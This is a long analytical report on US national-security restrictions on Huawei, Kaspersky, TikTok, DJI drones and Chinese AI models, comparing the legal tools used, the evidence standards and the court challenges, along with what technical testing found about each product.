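# Why some foreign technology risks get banned while comparable ones are ignored

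## The five cases and what counts as a ban

Since 2017 the United States has restricted several foreign technology products on national security grounds. The best known are telecom equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, and drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI. Since January 2025 a number of American agencies and states have also blocked Chinese AI models. Officials justify nearly all of these measures by arguing that a hostile government could use the product to spy on Americans or to tamper with something they depend on. The same argument applies to many other foreign products that have stayed on sale.

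The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new DJI drones on 22 December 2025 but kept approving new foreign-made home routers until March 2026. Most devices that transmit by radio need FCC approval before a company can sell them in the US. The FCC blocked the drones by adding them to its Covered List, a register of equipment judged to be an unacceptable security risk. Congress had ordered a security audit of DJI's products a year earlier, but DJI told a federal court in its *Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that as far as it knew no agency had ever examined them. DJI is suing, so this is an interested party's account, but the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) does rest on a finding about foreign-made drones as a class. A month before the FCC blocked the drones, the security journalist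 Brian Krebs had written that much of the router industry ships products that are already insecure when customers unpack them, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *After TikTok* (2026).

### The five products

Huawei makes the equipment that phone and internet carriers run their networks on, and by 2018 it was the world's largest supplier. The main early warning came in 2012, when the House intelligence committee said that Huawei and its smaller Chinese competitor ZTE gave Chinese spies ample opportunity to plant malicious hardware or software in American networks (Corrigan, Fontanez and Kratsios, 2022, *Banned in D.C.*). The heavy restrictions began in late 2017, when Congress kept both companies out of certain Defense Department systems, including missile defence. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying their equipment and from hiring contractors that used it. The FCC stopped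 carriers from spending federal subsidies on the equipment in November 2019, and in December 2020 it ordered carriers eligible for those subsidies to remove what they had already installed.

Kaspersky Lab sells antivirus software, which needs privileged access to the whole computer it protects and stays in contact with its maker to fetch updates and compare findings. *Cybersecurity Risk From Kaspersky to TikTok* (Sutherland and Dempsey, 2025) recounts how American officials grew worried because the company's owners, analysts and some of its servers were in Russia, under Russian intelligence law. In 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, gave federal agencies 90 days to plan the removal of Kaspersky products, heard the company's reply, and then ordered the removal. The government did nothing comparable for private customers until 2024, when the Commerce Department essentially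 banned Kaspersky from doing business in the United States. It was the first time the department had used its powers over foreign information technology in this way.

TikTok, a short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, has the most complicated history of the five. President Trump issued two orders against it in August 2020. President Biden repealed one in 2021 and kept the other, which required ByteDance to give up the app. Three years of negotiation followed over a plan to store American data in Texas, out of Chinese reach. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025, and a few days later Trump, back in office, told the Justice Department not to enforce it. In January 2026 the American and Chinese governments approved a deal that gave control of the US business to a group of investors with Trump's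 backing.

DJI is the world's largest drone maker, and police departments, utilities and hobbyists fly its drones. The US Army told its units to stop using them in 2017. According to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026), the Pentagon put the company on its list of alleged Chinese military companies in October 2022. That list bars the Defense Department from contracting with DJI. In August 2026 an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the listing, as Godoy and Freifeld (2026) reported in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*. The December 2025 entry on the Covered List includes every foreign-made drone, whoever makes it, but it treats DJI more harshly than most. According to *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, DJI and its Chinese competitor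 Autel would stay on the list even if they moved production to the United States.

Chinese AI models are the newest case and the least settled. People use them through chatbot apps and websites, and some are also open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify them without the developer. NASA blocked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek in late January 2025, citing security and privacy, and was not the first federal agency to do so. Texas, which had taken TikTok off state devices in December 2022, later added 26 Chinese technology and AI companies to its list of technology that state employees may not use. These early measures applied only to government staff.

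### The restriction ladder

News reports use the word "ban" for all of this, and it covers too much. Texas "banned" an app by keeping it off official phones. The FCC "banned" DJI and left its existing models in the shops. A restriction ladder with six rungs separates the outcomes:

- 0: no action
- 1: an official warning
- 2: a ban on government purchase or use
- 3: a block on new models
- 4: a ban on sale or service, including laws that demand a change of owner and impose a ban if it does not happen
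- 5: compulsory removal of installed products

Each case is listed at the highest rung it has reached, with a note of whom the measure binds. Duke's order that federal agencies uninstall Kaspersky belongs on rung 2 because the government was clearing its own computers, and the appeals court that upheld a parallel ban by Congress treated that ban as a decision about what the government buys. Rung 5 is for cases where the government makes somebody else remove a product. The FCC's 2019 rule on subsidies also fits best on rung 2, since it withheld public money but left carriers free to spend their own.

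The gap between rungs 3 and 4 matters most for DJI. A Covered List entry, which is rung 3, stops new approvals, but models that already have one can stay on sale. This is milder than it sounds in the first year but gets harsher with time. The manufacturer also cannot make changes to an old model that would need a fresh approval, so its product line gradually ages out of the market. DJI partly faced rung 4 as well, because the FCC set aside approvals it had granted in the 30 days before the listing. By DJI's count, this affected 14 products, five of them drones.

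The FCC has since moved closer to an actual ban. In October 2025 it voted to let itself bar previously approved equipment in certain cases, and in July 2026 its staff proposed using that power against nine companies' drones, drone components and surveillance cameras. According to Popa (2026), in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, the proposal would cover DJI models with laser scanners, thermal cameras or spraying equipment, with comments open until 2 September. Even then, the restrictions on DJI would reach only rung 4. The lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht, writing in sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026), told pilots they could keep flying the drones they already owned.

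The top two rungs differ less for software. A drone mostly works without its manufacturer, but an antivirus program that no longer gets updates soon stops being worth having, so an order that ends the service has much of the effect of an order to uninstall.

| Case | First official warning | Main restriction | Highest rung | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 2012, House intelligence committee | December 2020, order to remove installed equipment | 5, for carriers eligible for federal subsidies | Removal still under way in May 2025 |
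| Kaspersky | 2017, Homeland Security directive | 2024, Commerce Department ban | 4, nationwide | In force |
| TikTok | August 2020, two presidential orders | 2024, sale-or-ban law | 4, nationwide | Suspended from January 2025; joint venture in January 2026 |
| DJI | 2017, US Army order to its own units | December 2025, Covered List | 3, nationwide | In force; DJI is challenging it in court |
| Chinese AI models | January 2025, blocks by federal agencies | Bans on official devices | 2, in some agencies and states, as of early 2026 | Varies by agency and state |

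Enforcement has its own column because of TikTok. In law, TikTok reached the same level of restriction as Kaspersky, but in May 2025, four months after the Supreme Court's ruling, Americans could still get it from their app stores. Sutherland and Dempsey take this as a sign that the US may struggle to ban a product that huge numbers of people use personally, particularly one a president has come to admire. A theory of why TikTok "got banned" therefore has to explain both why Congress passed the law and why the executive branch then did not enforce it.

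The opposite mistake is to count an unused power as a restriction. Trump's executive order of May 2019 let the Commerce Department block transactions in risky foreign technology, and the press thought it was aimed at Huawei and ZTE. The department never used it against either company, so it doesn't count among the restrictions on Huawei.

A ban's breadth can also mislead. The 2018 ban on federal purchases of equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies did not bind states, cities or school districts. Corrigan and colleagues found in procurement records that at least 1,681 state and local bodies bought equipment or services from the five companies between 2015 and 2021. Some of those purchases came before the federal ban, so the figure does not measure how many bodies bought despite it. It does show how many public buyers a rung 2 measure can leave uncovered.

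### Six candidate explanations

The official explanation is technical exposure, meaning what a product would let a hostile government see, change or switch off. It is judged by how much access the product has, how many people and systems it reaches, and who controls its updates. Kaspersky's software had about as much access as any program can have, and Huawei's equipment carried other people's traffic. If exposure determines the response, products with similar exposure should end up on similar rungs. Exposure is separate from confirmed misuse, which means public evidence that somebody used the product for spying or sabotage. Corrigan and colleagues report that Huawei equipment figured in a long-running theft of data from the African Union's headquarters. But they write that nobody can tell whether the security holes researchers have found in Chinese equipment are deliberate backdoors or ordinary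 bugs.

Another possible explanation is salience, the attention that the press, the public and legislators give an issue at a given time. On this account, a product can carry the same risk for years until a sudden, visible "focusing event" puts it on the agenda. Huawei's five quiet years after the 2012 warning seem to support this. But in 2017 China also passed a law obliging its companies to assist state intelligence work, which arguably increased the risk itself. The dates alone can't show whether salience or the increased risk explains the change.

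Lobbying could work for or against a ban. Rival lobbying means paid efforts by a product's competitors to have it restricted, while users and investors may pay for lobbying against restrictions. If lobbying matters, bans should be more likely where American competitors stand to gain and the product's users are few or badly organised. Neither hardware case fits this neatly. Huawei faced no viable American competitor in some of its markets. DJI went on the list even though it had many influential users. In a letter that Reuters quoted in *Chinese dronemaker DJI urges US to complete security review*, the company wrote that more than 80% of the 1,800-odd state and local police and emergency agencies with drone programmes used its technology.

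Economic competition can contribute to a ban even without lobbying, since a government may want a domestic industry for its own reasons. The drone listing is an unusually clear example. The interagency finding behind it states that drones "must be produced in the United States", partly so that American manufacturers can meet wartime demand, and it applies to drones from allied countries as much as to Chinese ones. Power inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, are a stranger example. The FCC listed foreign-made inverters in July 2026, and three weeks later the Pentagon decided that those eligible for a tax credit for domestic manufacturing did not pose the risk after all, according to the FCC's notice of August 2026. That exemption also has a security element, because the credit excludes products made with material help from certain prohibited foreign companies. Replacement cost,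 what users and taxpayers must spend to remove a product and buy a substitute, weighs against a ban. According to Corrigan and colleagues, a basic camera from the Chinese company Hikvision costs about $90, while similar Canadian, Japanese and South Korean models cost more than twice as much.

Those four are the usual candidates, and the history of the cases adds two more. One is alliances and trade bargaining. A government can press its allies to copy a restriction, or trade it away, and the TikTok dispute ended in a deal that Beijing had to approve. The other is the supply of legal tools. Before the late 2010s, Corrigan and colleagues note, the United States had systems for controlling exports and foreign investment but none for controlling technology coming in. Officials worried about Huawei in 2012 had few legal tools to use against it. By 2025, the law would add DJI to the Covered List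 by default if no agency made a finding in time.

All six explanations can be partly true at once, and in any single case most of them usually are. DJI's drones carry cameras over sensitive places, its American competitors want its customers, the US government wants a domestic drone industry, and a statutory deadline was approaching. Any one of these facts could support a convincing account of the DJI case.

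Explaining the bans requires comparing the five cases with foreign technologies of similar exposure that the government did not restrict, or restricted only years later. Adding more banned products would not help. The five all come from China or Russia, handle private data, and have made headlines, but they were selected because governments restricted them, and unrestricted products may have all the same features. Even if testers found security flaws in all five, that would explain the bans only if flaws were rarer in products that stayed on sale, which also have some flaws because no technology is perfectly secure.

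TP-Link routers made up an estimated half of the American home and small-business market in 2025, and officials feared that Beijing could secretly compel the company to help it spy. No public evidence showed that this had happened, but the same was true of other products that the government restricted. In May 2025, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to stop future sales, and by October the department had reportedly proposed a ban. The routers were still on sale at the end of the year.

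The status of the comparison cases changes, however. The FCC put foreign-made routers on the Covered List on 23 March 2026, and added inverters and advanced robots on 28 July. A study done in December 2025 would have classed routers as "left alone", and one done the following autumn would have classed them under rung 3. It is better to compare cases over time and ask why drones were added in December and routers in March, or why Kaspersky's private customers had seven years longer than its government ones. If a router was no more dangerous in March 2026 than a year earlier, its technical exposure can't explain the timing of the restriction.

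## The legal tools and how much proof each one requires

The law explains some of the odd timing. An agency can act against a product only when a statute gives it the power, and each power has its own procedure and standard of evidence. Six powers account for nearly all the American restrictions on the five products. They require at most a reasoned judgement that a product or company poses a risk, not confirmed misuse, and Congress does not have to make any finding when it writes a restriction itself.

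| Tool | Who decides | What they must find | What the public sees | How a company can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing ban in a defence act (Huawei, 2018) | Congress | Nothing set in advance | The statute, hearings and reports | A constitutional lawsuit |
| Binding directive to agencies (Kaspersky, 2017) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A known or reasonably suspected security risk to federal systems | The directive | A reply, if the department allows one, then a lawsuit |
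| Covered List (DJI, 2025) | Security agencies, the Commerce Department or Congress; the FCC publishes the result | An "unacceptable risk" to national security or Americans' safety | The entry and usually a short finding | An appeal inside the FCC, then a court |
| Entity List (Huawei, 2019) | A committee of several departments, with Commerce in the chair | Specific facts that give reasonable cause to think the company threatens US interests | A brief official notice | A petition to the same committee; court review is narrow |
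| ICTS rules (Kaspersky, 2024) | Secretary of Commerce | A link to a foreign adversary, plus an undue or unacceptable risk | The final decision, without classified material | A reply within 30 days of the first decision, then a lawsuit |
| Dedicated statute (TikTok, 2024) | Congress | Nothing set in advance | The statute, hearings and reports | A constitutional lawsuit |

### What officials had to show

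Congress has the most freedom to act. Section 889 of the defence authorization act for 2019, the yearly law that sets military policy, banned federal purchases from Huawei. It also barred contractors that used Huawei equipment, and Sutherland and Dempsey write that Congress hoped this would push private carriers into dropping it. The main constitutional limit is the rule against bills of attainder, laws that punish a named party without a trial. Kaspersky invoked that rule against a similar purchasing ban and lost in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The judges found the ban a reasonable purchasing decision, given a "not insignificant probability" that the software could have compromised federal systems and the damage that would have followed. Under that test, a modest probability is enough if the possible harm is large. Huawei's suit against section 889 failed on largely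 the same reasoning.

In 2017, Homeland Security gave Kaspersky more of a hearing than the law required. Lawyers for Acting Secretary Elaine Duke gave the company the same binder she had received, which held several hundred pages of unclassified material. Before she decided, Kaspersky submitted a thick file of its own and made its case in person. Daniel Sutherland, who wrote approvingly of the process, was close to the work and later became the first chief counsel of the department's cybersecurity agency, but the procedure itself is a matter of record.

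The FCC keeps the Covered List but doesn't decide what goes on it. According to the FCC's *Respondents’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the agency must add whatever the security agencies or Congress have judged an unacceptable risk. The first version of the list, in March 2021, therefore included the five companies in section 889, and Kaspersky was added a year later because of Duke's 2017 directive. In November 2022 the FCC stopped approving new telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, as the Congressional Research Service's *New FCC Rules Ban Authorizations for Equipment Posing National Security Risks* (2023) sets out. A decision about what federal agencies should buy had become a limit on what anybody could buy, without any official having to produce new evidence.

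Getting off the list is slow. DJI asked the FCC to reconsider in January 2026. It then filed its *Petition for Review of a Ruling of the Federal Communications Commission* (2026) in February, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment. The FCC replied that because its staff had made the listing, DJI had to get a ruling from the full Commission before it could go to court. In June, with the listing still in force, the FCC's *Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology* (2026) opened another round of comments, which ran until 28 August. The FCC also said that it had had no choice about the listing.

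The Entity List cuts a foreign company off from American parts and software unless the exporter gets a licence, but it doesn't restrict the sale of the company's products in the United States. The Commerce Department added Huawei in May 2019. The committee that decides on listings needs "specific and articulable facts" to add a company, but those facts can point to a future risk as well as past conduct. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Congress has exempted these decisions from most ordinary court review.

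The ICTS rules give the executive branch its broadest power over private buyers. The Commerce Department must show that a company is under a foreign adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction, and that dealing with it creates an undue or unacceptable risk. Kaspersky's base in Russia did much to satisfy both conditions. The department announced in June 2024 that it would ban new sales from July and updates to existing customers from the end of September.

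### TikTok in 2020 and 2025

Trump's 2020 attempt to ban TikTok used a law that isn't among the six tools, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets a president block commercial dealings in response to a foreign threat, and the Commerce Department used it to order app stores to drop TikTok. Two exceptions in the act turned out to matter. A president may not use it to regulate, even indirectly, personal communications that transfer nothing of value or the import or export of informational materials such as films, publications and news.

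Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked the app store ban in September 2020, a few hours before it was due to start. He reasoned that TikTok's videos were informational materials and that many of its users' messages were personal communications. Judge Wendy Beetlestone, in Philadelphia, blocked a wider set of restrictions in October, after three TikTok creators sued. Nichols blocked the wider restrictions too in December, and also found that the department had failed to consider obvious alternatives to a ban.

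Both judges also had doubts about the evidence. Nichols thought the government had given a good deal of evidence about the threat from China but rather less about the threat from TikTok, and Beetlestone noted that officials described the threat in hypothetical terms. But stronger evidence against ByteDance would not have saved the order, because the exceptions did not exclude dangerous apps.

Congress wrote those exceptions, so it could pass a law that avoided them. The 2024 law named TikTok and ByteDance, which meant nobody had to make a finding about either. For other apps controlled by a foreign adversary, the president must first give public notice and report to Congress. TikTok still challenged the law on constitutional grounds, but its bill of attainder claim failed in the D.C. Circuit, and it raised only its free speech claim at the Supreme Court.

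The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They used intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about data collection had nothing to do with what the videos said. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to. The Court found that keeping China from gathering data on 170 million American users was important enough. TikTok argued that there was no sign China had done this, but the Court said the government could reasonably infer that it might. The justices also deferred to officials' conclusion that storing the data in Texas would not solve the problem.

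The government also argued that Beijing could covertly shape what Americans saw. The Court didn't need to rely on that argument because, in its view, Congress would have passed the law over the data risk alone. It also declined to look at the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad it had declined, because secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

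The type of law explains only part of the difference in results. By 2024 officials had spent years negotiating with TikTok and could explain in much more detail why its data plan fell short. But the 2020 order failed on a point that more evidence could not have fixed, and TikTok, under the same suspicion, faced no enforceable ban until Congress acted. The executive branch then did not carry out that ban.

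### How a deadline listed DJI

Section 1709 of the defence act for 2025 put the burden on DJI's side. Congress gave "an appropriate national security agency" one year, until 23 December 2025, to decide whether equipment from DJI and Autel posed an unacceptable risk. sUAS News' *US Lawmakers Propose Strict Scrutiny of DJI and Autel Drones* (2024) reproduced the text, which allowed for three endings:

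- If an agency found a risk, the FCC had to list the companies within 30 days.
- If no agency decided, the FCC had to list them anyway.
- If an agency cleared them, it had to report to eight congressional committees, and every other national security agency then had 180 days to review the decision and send in a report of its own.

Congress never said which agency should audit DJI. An official who cleared the company would have had to defend a Chinese drone maker before eight committees, while doing nothing took no effort and had the same result as a damning audit.

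Nobody seems to have started a review. DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026) reports that DJI wrote to five agencies in March, June and December 2025 to ask for one. According to her office's *Stefanik, Moolenaar, Crawford Request National Security Review of Chinese Drone Manufacturers*, Representative Elise Stefanik, who had secured the provision, and two Republican committee chairmen also urged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to speed up a review.

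The FCC relied on a finding about foreign-made drones from an interagency body that the White House had convened. The finding arrived on 21 December, two days before the deadline. DroneXL (2025), a trade site fiercely critical of the ban, wrote that DJI had been banned "by default", which isn't quite right legally, because the default clause never took effect.

In practice, the default still decided the outcome for DJI, because the FCC would have had to list the company within days if the interagency finding had never arrived. The finding covers DJI and Autel by citing section 1709, without naming either company. Its evidence is about drones in general: security at the World Cup, battlefield use in Ukraine, smuggling by cartels, and foreign laws that could force a manufacturer to hand over data.

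If Congress had written the clause so that a missing audit meant no listing, the government would have had no decision under section 1709. DJI's Chinese-built drones would still have gone on the list in December, along with every other foreign-made drone, because the White House wanted that for its own reasons. But the company could have avoided the listing by building drones in the United States. The clause's default explains the harsher part of the restriction, which applies to DJI wherever it builds its drones.

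There is a reasonable case for a clause like this. Officials had worried about DJI since at least 2017, and a deadline with consequences can force agencies to stop putting off a decision. But that works only if the agencies dislike the consequence, and here the automatic result was what the ban's supporters wanted. The idea has spread anyway. An amendment to the next year's defence bill, posted by the House Rules Committee, would have applied the same one-year default to equipment from any company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction.

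### The blacked-out page

DJI's other court case concerns the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which has its own legal test. The Defense Department listed DJI as a "military-civil fusion contributor", meaning roughly that it contributes to China's defence industry and knowingly receives state help through programmes that military planners started. The D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), decided on 14 August, shows how little evidence can be enough and where the government can still fail.

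Courts uphold such findings if they rest on "substantial evidence", which means only evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. To show that DJI had received state help, the Pentagon cited a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognised the company as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that comes with tax breaks and subsidies. DJI's lawyers said the company had never received anything through that status, but the judges thought the Pentagon could fairly infer from the article that it had.

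The appeals court did not settle the other half of the definition, that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. Officials had blacked out everything except the heading in the section of the Pentagon's report that covered this. The lower court had upheld the finding without reading the hidden text, by piecing together arguments from the government's lawyers and other parts of the report. The appeals court said judges may not do that, because they have to assess the reasons the agency actually gave, and here there was "no publicly stated rationale". It sent the case back so that the lower court could read the classified version and decide whether DJI or its lawyers may see any of it.

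DJI stays on the list in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. The court did not decide whether the hidden evidence is sound. In June 2026 the Pentagon had also issued a new list with new reasons for including DJI, among them a Chinese government award called "Single Champion", and the court did not decide whether those reasons were valid either.

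DJI had also complained that it got no warning before the listing, and lost. Four days later, Hesai, which makes the laser sensors that driver-assistance systems use to map their surroundings, won with the same complaint. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before making the listing final.

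The companies got different results because they made different arguments. Hesai pointed out that the list automatically shuts it out of certain government contracts. DJI instead claimed that the label had broadly driven it out of its business, which is hard to argue for the world's largest drone maker, and so it forfeited the argument that worked for Hesai. Hesai's victory was also limited, because the court left its designation in place while the Pentagon redid the procedure properly.

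### Secret evidence and structural evidence

Governments often learn about spying from sources they would lose if they published what they learned, which is the argument for letting them act on classified evidence. Structural evidence, such as who owns a company, where its engineers work, and which laws bind it, is usually public. Its defenders rightly note that a manufacturer can change a drone's software a month after an inspector finds nothing wrong with it, so who controls the manufacturer may be better evidence of risk than the inspection. Waiting for confirmed misuse also means acting only after the damage is done.

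Structural evidence applies to many products at once. Concern about Chinese law may justify restricting any given connected product from China, but it can't explain why officials chose one over another.

The due-process objection applies mainly to secret evidence. A company can't correct mistakes in a case it can't see, and the Pentagon does make mistakes. On 7 August 2026 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese biotechnology company, after finding all three reasons for it factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Sutherland and Dempsey say a hearing helps the official too, since the company might explain parts of its product that outsiders have misread.

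In the Hesai case, the government argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties to Beijing by spinning off assets or concealing who owns them. The judges weren't persuaded, because Hesai is publicly traded and had already been on the list, so it had known for months that the Pentagon was looking at it. The judges left room for officials to postpone notice when they can show a specific need, and to protect classified material.

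That seems about the right place to draw the line, and the Kaspersky case is the best evidence that the government can still act under that standard. In 2017, Homeland Security disclosed its whole file, heard the company's response, and still ordered the software's removal. One case can't prove much, but it suggests that a fair hearing delays the government by a few months and may not save the company.

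### What the law leaves open

A lack of legal power explains part of Kaspersky's seven-year gap. In 2017 Homeland Security could give orders about federal computers but not private ones. The Commerce Department got power over private computers in 2019 and wrote the procedures for using it in January 2021, so the missing power explains a little over three years. Officials then had a working tool for another three and a half years before using it on Kaspersky, and something other than the law must explain that delay.

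TikTok's history fits the legal explanation better, since the courts delayed a restriction the White House already wanted. DJI's does too, because Congress had set the deadline a year in advance. The different legal tools also explain why DJI's approved models stayed on sale while an ICTS decision required Kaspersky to stop all sales.

The legal tools do much less to explain why one company is targeted rather than another. The Commerce Department could have used its ICTS powers against TP-Link's routers in 2024 as readily as it used them against Kaspersky. In court, DJI asked why the Pentagon hadn't also listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which it said had the same Chinese technology-centre status and also made products with military uses. The judges answered that an agency has to explain a departure from its own earlier position, but doesn't have to investigate every similar company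 before it lists one. A listed company can therefore make officials defend the evidence against it, but it can't make them explain why a competitor isn't listed.

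## What technical testing found about Huawei, Kaspersky, TikTok and DJI

None of the legal powers required officials to test a product before restricting it, but since 2010 government laboratories, security firms and academics have examined Huawei's network equipment, TikTok's app and DJI's drones in some detail, and Kaspersky's software in less. They found flaws or worrying features in all four. TikTok is the only one with undisputed public evidence that somebody used the product to spy on people, and the only one whose ban the government chose not to enforce.

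### Exposure and the grades of evidence

Assessing a product's technical exposure requires knowing its access, its reach, who controls its updates, and whether a government can force its maker to cooperate. The last factor was much the same for all four products when Washington acted against them, because Chinese or Russian law bound each company. The other three differ a good deal.

| Product | What it can reach | American users | Who controls updates |
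|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei equipment | Traffic of everyone on the network, including people who never chose Huawei | Mostly small and rural carriers | Huawei, through patches and maintenance contracts |
| Kaspersky antivirus | Every file on the computer | Households and businesses, some in critical infrastructure | Kaspersky, which can change its detection rules daily |
| TikTok | Whatever the phone's permissions allow, plus what each user watches | 170 million people | ByteDance until the 2026 deal, through app stores and settings sent from its servers |
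| DJI drones | Camera footage, flight paths and the app on the pilot's phone | Most police and emergency drone programmes, plus hobbyists | DJI |

Exposure describes what could happen. Evidence about what has happened, or what a tester has shown to be possible, comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

- Confirmed misuse: public evidence of actual spying or sabotage.
- Demonstrated flaw or undisclosed data flow: a tester has shown a weakness that an attacker could use, or data going somewhere the maker hadn't told users about.
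- Structural access only: the product has the access and a hostile government has a hold over its maker, but nobody has shown anything wrong with it.
- No adverse finding: examiners looked and found nothing, and no hostile government has a hold over the maker.

The grades are based on what the public can check, so they don't measure how dangerous a product is. A product can get a bad grade for a bug that its maker fixed in a week, and a well-hidden backdoor would get no grade until someone found it.

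### Huawei

The warning that shaped American policy on Huawei involved very little technical work. Rogers and Ruppersberger (2012), who led the House intelligence committee, set out the results of its eleven-month inquiry in *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues Posed by Chinese Telecommunications*. They said the committee lacked the expertise to review particular equipment comprehensively. Its staff interviewed executives in Shenzhen, asked Huawei and ZTE for documents and called both companies to a hearing. The companies provided almost no internal documents, and one said it could release none without the Chinese government's approval.

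The committee concluded that Americans could not trust either company to be free of foreign state influence. It said companies around the country had experienced "odd or alerting incidents" with the equipment, but it named none of them and put further material in a classified annex. By the standard used here, the public version establishes structural access and a lack of candour.

Huawei opened a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), in 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Its staff of about 40 worked for Huawei but needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say over what they tested. From 2014 a board chaired by the NCSC's chief executive, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported on the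 centre's work every year, and Ernst & Young audited its independence.

The oversight board for Huawei's British testing centre concluded in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that Britain had sufficiently mitigated any risks from Huawei's role in critical networks. The board's assessment then got worse. In 2018 the centre's staff examined 39 products, up from 27 the year before, and told British phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, according to the board's report on that year's work. Some flaws they had already reported were still in newer versions. Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was also so disorderly that the testers couldn't be sure the code they had inspected was the code running in British networks.

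The board's findings for 2019 were harsher still. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) covers 42 product tests and four tests of whole network deployments. HCSEC staff found factory-set passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors in parts of the software that anyone on the network could reach. Some flaws in fixed broadband equipment were serious enough that phone companies had to take what the board called "extraordinary action". Huawei introduced another major flaw while repairing them, so the NCSC told it to rewrite the code. The number of reported problems rose significantly that year, though the NCSC attributed this to better testing and a few badly written components, not to worse equipment overall.

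The NCSC said in both reports that it didn't believe the defects came from Chinese state interference, which was Washington's main concern. It blamed poor engineering, which many kinds of attacker could exploit, and as far as it knew nobody had used the 2019 flaws against a British network. This judgement covers only the defects the testers found, and can't rule out others they missed. But the people who made it had looked hardest, and had access to far more of Huawei's code than any American official is known to have had.

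By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed everything the centre reported that year, and the testers had matched source code to finished software for eight versions of its products. The board still saw no overall improvement in quality. Britain had by then told phone companies to stop buying some Huawei equipment, because of new American export rules rather than a newly discovered flaw. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, the NCSC worried that the rules would leave it unable to vouch for some products. Huawei was already replacing American components with others, and the testers would have to start over on the new designs.

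Two episodes come closer to showing misuse. One is the African Union data theft, but nobody has publicly shown that Huawei took part. The other is a December 2021 Bloomberg report, citing former officials, that Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a Huawei software update on a carrier's network in 2012. Huawei denied it, and neither the Australian nor the American government has published the evidence. The public evidence so far establishes several hundred flaws in Huawei's products, but not misuse.

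### Kaspersky

In October 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen secret files from the home computer of a man who worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), apparently after spotting them through his Kaspersky antivirus program. A few days later the *New York Times* reported that American officials had learned of such searches through Israeli spies, who had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian hackers use its software to look for the code names of American programmes. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources.

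Kaspersky published its own account that autumn. It said that in 2014 its software had detected hacking tools on a computer in Maryland and copied an archive of suspicious files back to the company, as it would with any new malware. The archive contained source code and four documents with classification markings. An analyst told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the files deleted, and the company said it had shared them with nobody. It also said the user had switched off his antivirus to install a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, which infected the machine with a backdoor that other people could have used. In December 2017 Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA software developer in Maryland, pleaded guilty to keeping classified material at home. Press reports identified him as the computer's user, but the charges against him did not mention Kaspersky.

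The two accounts agree that Kaspersky's software copied American secrets from a private computer to the company in Moscow, and that nobody at the company set out to steal them. They differ over whether Russian intelligence could see the files, and no government has published evidence on that. Germany's cyber security agency said in October 2017 that it had no evidence of misconduct by the company or of weaknesses in its software. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the agency warned against Kaspersky products, citing the war and the software's deep access to computers rather than a technical finding.

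Testers did find ordinary flaws. In 2019 a journalist at the German computer magazine *c't* discovered that Kaspersky's software had been inserting a unique code into the web pages its users visited, which would have let any website track them. Kaspersky fixed the flaw. Strictly, the product's grade is "demonstrated flaw", but this flaw had little to do with the American ban.

The Commerce Department gave its reasons for banning Kaspersky software nationwide in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024). One was jurisdiction, since Kaspersky did not dispute that it must comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Another was the software's access to users' computers. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and sends suspicious files to the company according to search rules that the company writes and can change every day. Somebody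 in Moscow could rewrite those rules to look for documents instead of viruses, which is more or less what the *New York Times* had described.

The department then listed ways Kaspersky could do harm without planting anything. It could withhold protection against a particular virus from selected customers, or tell Russian hackers which computers were running vulnerable software. This is the most persuasive part of the reasoning, because inspecting the program would not reveal these actions. The department also said it didn't matter how well Kaspersky caught viruses, because the risk lay in how Russia could use Kaspersky strategically.

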